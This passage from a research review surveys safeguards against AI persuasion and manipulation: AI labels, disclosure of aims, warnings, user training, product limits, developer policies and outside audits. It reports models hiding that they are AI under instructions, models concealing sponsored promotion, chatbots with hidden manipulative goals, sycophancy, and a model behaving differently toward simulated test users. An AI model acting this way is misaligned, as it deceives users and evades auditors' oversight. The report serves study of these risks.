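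Some restrictions could also make assistants less useful or less safe. New York bars chatbots from using what a minor said about their health or personal life in an earlier session, or more than twelve hours ago. This blocks the kind of emotional profiling that worries Rosenberg, but it would also stop a homework assistant from remembering that a pupil is dyslexic. A chatbot might also have to ignore a mention of self-harm from the day before, although the law leaves the 2025 crisis duties in place and a court might treat them as an exception. Adam's Law avoids this problem by exempting information needed for a child's safety from its limits on memory.

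## Safeguards in design, testing and user training

Laws that require chatbots to identify themselves rest on the idea that people are harder to influence when they know they are talking to a machine. Several research groups have tested that idea, along with fuller disclosures, warnings and short training exercises. Researchers have done much less user testing of other safeguards, such as memory controls and marks on synthetic speech.

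### Disclosing that the speaker is an AI

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an argument written by GPT-4o for a policy such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants saw a label saying an expert AI model had written it, some saw a label saying a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The arguments raised support by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed that increase by 0.1 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points. About 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief does not explain the small difference.

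People have more opportunity to react to who is speaking in a conversation. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or other unsupported belief they held with GPT-4o, which argued against it. Some participants read that their partner was an AI, and others read that it was an "expert". Their confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, whichever description they had read. The comparison is weaker because only 45% of the expert group clearly wrote about their partner as a human and 21% suspected an AI, but excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

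Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) got a different result with a similar method in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. They recruited people with negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines, who debated a conspiracy theory about the disease with Claude Sonnet 4. One group knew it was an AI, while the other believed it was a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. The researchers used typing delays and spelling mistakes to support the deception. Compared with people who chatted about the fire department, confidence in the theory fell by 7.9 points among those who knew they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 points among those who believed they were talking to a human.

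Some of that gap may come from who remained in the human group. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking with a human, and the roughly 180 who stayed may have been unusually trusting. If the excluded people had not changed their minds, the advantage of the human label would shrink from 5.9 points to about 1.7. If they had shifted as much as the people who knew about the AI, it would be about 4 points. People may also care more about who is advising them on health, and if so, an impostor has more to gain there by hiding the use of AI.

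Users of ordinary assistants usually know they are talking to an AI without a label. In the week before the EU's disclosure duty took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults discuss a policy with a persuasive chatbot for *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. One group saw the EU's AI label on a card before the chat and on a banner throughout. Their views moved by 13.1 points, compared with 12.6 in the group without a label. At least 98% of every group knew they had talked with an AI, and almost 30% of the unlabelled group wrongly remembered seeing a label.

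A phone call has no screen to show a label, so a suspicious person has to ask. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI systems answer questions like "Are you a human?" Under ordinary instructions, most of the six text models disclosed that they were AI almost every time. Giving the model a simple persona, such as a 20-year-old called Jane, cut the rate to under half for most of them. When the instructions forbade disclosure, every model disclosed less than 1.5% of the time, and adding a line that told the model always to disclose raised the rate only to below 25%. GPT-4o disclosed more often in speech than in writing, while results for the other voice system were mixed, so text tests cannot replace voice tests.

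Gausen and colleagues want developers to train models to admit they are AI when asked, so that a business cannot switch this off with an instruction. That would help someone who wonders whether a customer-service agent is real, but not a parent who hears a cloned voice begging for ransom money and never thinks to ask.

### Disclosing the aim

A third group in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr saw the AI label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal. Their views moved by only 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other two groups. They stayed in the conversation, writing slightly more messages than the unlabelled group, and reported more counterarguing. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties against it, which gives campaigns a reason to resist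 a rule requiring this disclosure.

The researchers had told all participants, including those whose views moved by 13 points, that the chatbot was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The extra details about its position and methods seem to explain the difference in results, although the experiment cannot show which detail mattered.

Two commercial experiments also found no clear benefit from disclosure. Salvi and colleagues found that a warning and "Sponsored" labels reduced choices of sponsored books by an amount that could be due to chance. In the other experiment, revealing the bank's interest did not measurably help people choose between savings plans. Neither disclosure explained how the chatbot would steer people, for instance by adding caveats to rival books. A travel assistant could likewise disclose that it earns a commission without revealing its instructions to leave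 out cheaper insurers. Few companies would volunteer that they give such instructions, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures of purpose need to be binding and open to audit.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested telling users an AI's likely aim during the conversation. They had 488 Americans seek advice from an AI with a harmful hidden goal, such as pushing someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. After the AI's third reply, half the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw a tag under each suspect reply naming the kind of pressure it used, and could click it to see the phrase, the tactic and the likely motive. Participants' beliefs moved towards the AI's goal by 3.3 points with the tags and 15.3 without them.

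No product could copy this interface yet. The AI planned each tactic before writing, and the interface took its tags from that plan. When two of the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, they agreed only moderately (0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A language model hardly agreed with them (0.01 to 0.11). The experiment also had no group that saw only the notice, so that single sentence may have produced much of the effect.

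Even with the tags in view, participants confronted the AI about its motives in fewer than 5% of their messages, and in about 40% they carried on without any resistance. Tags also need a screen. Someone talking to an assistant while walking would have to hear the warnings, and spoken warnings after every suspect sentence would make the conversation hard to follow.

### Warnings and training

A general warning may help users resist AI persuasion even if they don't know a particular AI's instructions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before a political conversation with an AI, some participants read a short warning that people can instruct language models to persuade, and that such models may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in people's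 views by about 48%, with a likely range of 37% to 60%. Also telling people which side the AI would argue for had no detectable additional effect.

The reductions were modest in points, at 1.8 in the first experiment and 3.2 in the second. The percentage is also rough, because some of the movement was probably not persuasion. People who give an extreme rating once tend to give a milder one the next time, and this can look like persuasion when the AI usually argues against their starting views. Everyone had a persuasive conversation, so no group went without one for comparison. Participants read the warning only minutes before they needed it, whereas a daily user might stop noticing it within a week.

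Warnings have done less against flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot slightly less, but were about as sure that they were in the right and no more willing to apologise or make amends. The margins of error do not rule out a small benefit. Everyone talked with the flattering version, so the experiment also does not show how much influence the flattery had for a warning to reduce.

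One possible explanation is that a warning works when an AI argues against what people already think, because it prompts them to use objections they already have. Users have little to object to when a companion flatters them or a shopping assistant offers what they asked for. This would also fit the weak effect of the "Sponsored" labels, but testing it would require an experiment that varied only whether the AI agreed with the person.

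*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests a longer lesson, a tutorial called LLMimic in which people spend about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training. They first predict the next word in a text, then imitate sample answers, and finally choose the reply that would earn a higher reward. Along the way, they see how a model can pick up stereotypes from its training text and learn to use emotional appeals. A control group watched a video on the history of AI.

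Afterwards, the 274 participants talked to a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money out of them for no particular cause, or recommended hotels while promoting certain ones. The tutorial lowered the chatbot's odds of success (odds ratio 0.58). If the chatbot had persuaded half of the control group, it would have persuaded about 37% of the trained group, with a likely range of 26% to 49%. The benefit could therefore be large or almost nothing, and participants knew that the payments were imaginary. It is also unclear why the tutorial worked, since people who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly were no harder to persuade, and trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups.

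### The cost of resisting good advice

LLMimic made people less likely to go along with the chatbot in all three situations, including the appeal for Save the Children. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their lesson may make people resist honest persuasion as well as manipulation. Among people who gave money, those with the training gave more to the charity and less to the chatbot without a cause than untrained people did. This suggests some discernment, but the groups were small.

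DiGiuseppe and Robison provide clearer evidence of the downside. They instructed a chatbot to correct misconceptions truthfully, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. The message about the chatbot's political bias reduced its corrective effect by 28%. Among people who had firmly held a misconception, the share who abandoned it fell from 34% to 22%. The message also slightly lowered trust in AI chatbots generally. A politician could use the same method to turn supporters against accurate answers.

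The warning tested by Orchinik and Rand did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI. It could still lead people to reject more of AI's good advice, even if their general opinion of AI stays the same. Orchinik and Rand leave the warning's effect on beneficial persuasion to future work.

In the savings-plan experiment, 64% of people chose the better plan without advice, 87% with honest advice and 34% with misleading advice. Suppose that a warning made everyone ignore the chatbot, so that 64% chose well whatever it recommended. The warning would gain 30 points when the advice was misleading and lose 23 when it was honest, so it would help on average only if the share of misleading advice were above

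23 ÷ (23 + 30) ≈ 43%.

Few assistants are likely to be that bad. A useful warning has to make people more selective, and a test of it should randomly vary both the warning and the adviser's honesty. Smith and colleagues tested only a manipulative AI, so they could not measure how their tags would affect trust in an honest one that the software flagged by mistake.

### Limits built into products

Designers can also limit what an assistant does, so that less depends on the user's vigilance. Users have tested some of these limits, but mostly for their effect on attachment or appeal.

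| Limit | How it works | Evidence from users |
|---|---|---|
| Less relationship-seeking | The developer gives the model a more formal manner | Less attachment over a month; effect on persuasion not yet reported |
| Respect for goodbyes | The assistant ends the conversation when the user does | People left sooner than after manipulative replies |
| Session breaks | The product interrupts or stops long sessions | Only indirect: two weeks without AI slightly reduced loneliness |
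| Memory controls | Users inspect, delete or switch off stored information | Chatbots with and without memory had similar appeal; the trials did not test controls |
| Voice-clone restrictions | The service checks that the speaker has consented | Proposed and in use; effect on victims unmeasured |
| Marks on synthetic audio and video | The generator adds a hidden signal or a signed record | Mainly technical tests; the label experiments used text |

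A formal manner seems the most promising of these safeguards, because people in the month-long trial found the cold models about as helpful as the warm ones. It would disadvantage people who want a warm companion and are not harmed by one. Memory controls might do little if users never open the settings, and nothing in the trials so far suggests that switching memory off would make a single conversation much less persuasive. The controls could matter more for an assistant that stores which appeals have worked on someone, a kind of assistant those trials did not include.

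Restrictions on voice cloning work only if the service can verify whose voice it is copying. It could ask the speaker to read a randomly chosen sentence aloud, which would be harder for a fraudster with old recordings to supply. A ban on named celebrities is easier to get around, as Kramer and colleagues found when they gave ChatGPT unnamed photographs. Criminals can also run cloning software on their own computers, where no company checks how it is used.

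Marks on synthetic media have a similar gap. An audio watermark is a signal that software can detect but listeners cannot hear. Gausen and colleagues explain that it has to survive compression and changes of file format, and that someone has to run the detector. A news organisation can run it on a suspicious recording before publishing, but a person on a live call usually can't, because detecting synthetic speech as it streams remains an open technical problem. In a phone scam, the watermark may therefore help police establish that the voice was synthetic, but only after the victim has lost money.

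### Developers' thresholds and rules

A developer can test a model for manipulation as a dangerous capability before release, train the model not to manipulate people, or forbid manipulative uses in its terms of service. The leading companies have combined these approaches in different ways.

Google DeepMind has added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that identifies capabilities needing extra protection. King calls the threshold exploratory. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could cause severe harm, so it applies more to a propaganda campaign than to an assistant that becomes pushy through training. DeepMind bases its tests of models such as Gemini 3 Pro on its experiments with human participants, and has released the materials so that others can repeat the experiments.

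In its 2023 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four severe risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting autonomously. In April 2025 it took persuasion off the list and said it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. But OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, which still commits it to assessing harmful manipulation by its most capable models.

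Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but set no threshold, saying the capability was not well enough understood. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, forbids manipulation. If Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, the constitution treats that as a sign that something has gone wrong. This resembles the test of whether people feel "played" when they learn how someone changed their minds.

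Behaviour rules are weak when the company deploying a model wants it to manipulate users. In the book experiment, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all promoted sponsored titles and hid the promotion when the researchers instructed them to. Capability tests also have gaps, since DeepMind's published experiments covered only text.

OpenAI tested how persuasive GPT-4o's speech was for the model's system card, a safety report published in August 2024. Among more than 3,800 Americans, conversations with the AI voice shifted political opinions by about 65% as much as conversations with humans, and the effect had almost disappeared a week later. The test compared the AI voice with human voices, so it does not show whether speech is more persuasive than text. It also predates ChatGPT's full-duplex voice mode, which can listen while it speaks, and a single conversation is weak evidence of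 how an assistant might influence someone who has used it for months.

### Outside audits

Someone outside the company can look for a hidden aim by asking the assistant the same question many times. A language model's output is partly random, so a pattern across hundreds of answers is stronger evidence than a single recommendation. An auditor might open a new account, ask for travel insurance for a week in Spain, record which insurers the assistant names, and repeat the process with another new account.

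Suppose an honest assistant would name a certain insurer in 10% of its replies, and a sponsored one names it in 20%. Detecting that difference reliably takes about

7.84 × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 196 replies

from each version. The difficulty is finding the honest version, since an insurer may appear often because its policies are good. If a travel company has built its assistant on a publicly available model, the auditor can put the same question to that model without the company's instructions. Otherwise the auditor might supply a list of policies and swap the company names, to see whether the recommendation follows the terms or the brand.

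A hidden political aim is harder to catch because it surfaces less often. The chatbot in the eight-week field experiment raised basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. At that rate, an auditor would need about 87 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one mention. The auditor could speed this up by steering conversations toward jobs and money. But the chatbot argued against each user's view, so averaging results across supporters and opponents could make it look balanced. The auditor would have to pose as each in separate conversations and check whether the chatbot changed sides.

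Personalisation increases the number of replies an auditor has to collect, and memory makes collecting them take longer. An assistant that pushes expensive insurance only on anxious users will treat a new account fairly, so an auditor needs accounts with different histories to find the bias. Testing ten kinds of user with three lengths of history, at 392 replies for each comparison, takes 11,760 replies. A three-month history takes three months to build, unless the company lets auditors load an invented one. If the assistant chooses when to start a conversation, the auditor has to keep those accounts open and wait.

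Speech adds further variation. Gausen and colleagues put 20 questions to each text model under 35 sets of instructions and repeated each combination ten times, which made 7,000 tests. For speech, they asked the questions in six synthetic voices, which raised the number to 42,000. Each test was one question and one answer. In a live conversation, a pause or an interruption can change what follows, so an auditor cannot repeat the same call exactly. A transcript would also not show that an assistant sounded warm about the sponsor's policy and bored by the others, so auditors would need to measure the sound or have people rate it.

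When auditors use software to pose as users, models may treat these simulated users differently from real ones, as Gemini did in DeepMind's tests. Real users could donate their conversations instead, but these vary so much that auditors would lose the advantage of identical prompts.

Access to the company's records would avoid much of this. Salvi and colleagues note that auditing such systems is difficult without their objectives, constraints and logs. Auditors who could read the assistant's instructions could see whether it had been told to favour one insurer. They would still have to test its behaviour, because a preference acquired in training would not appear in the instructions. The company could make that testing easier by giving a random sample of users an assistant without the sponsor's instructions and letting auditors compare what those users bought with what other users bought.
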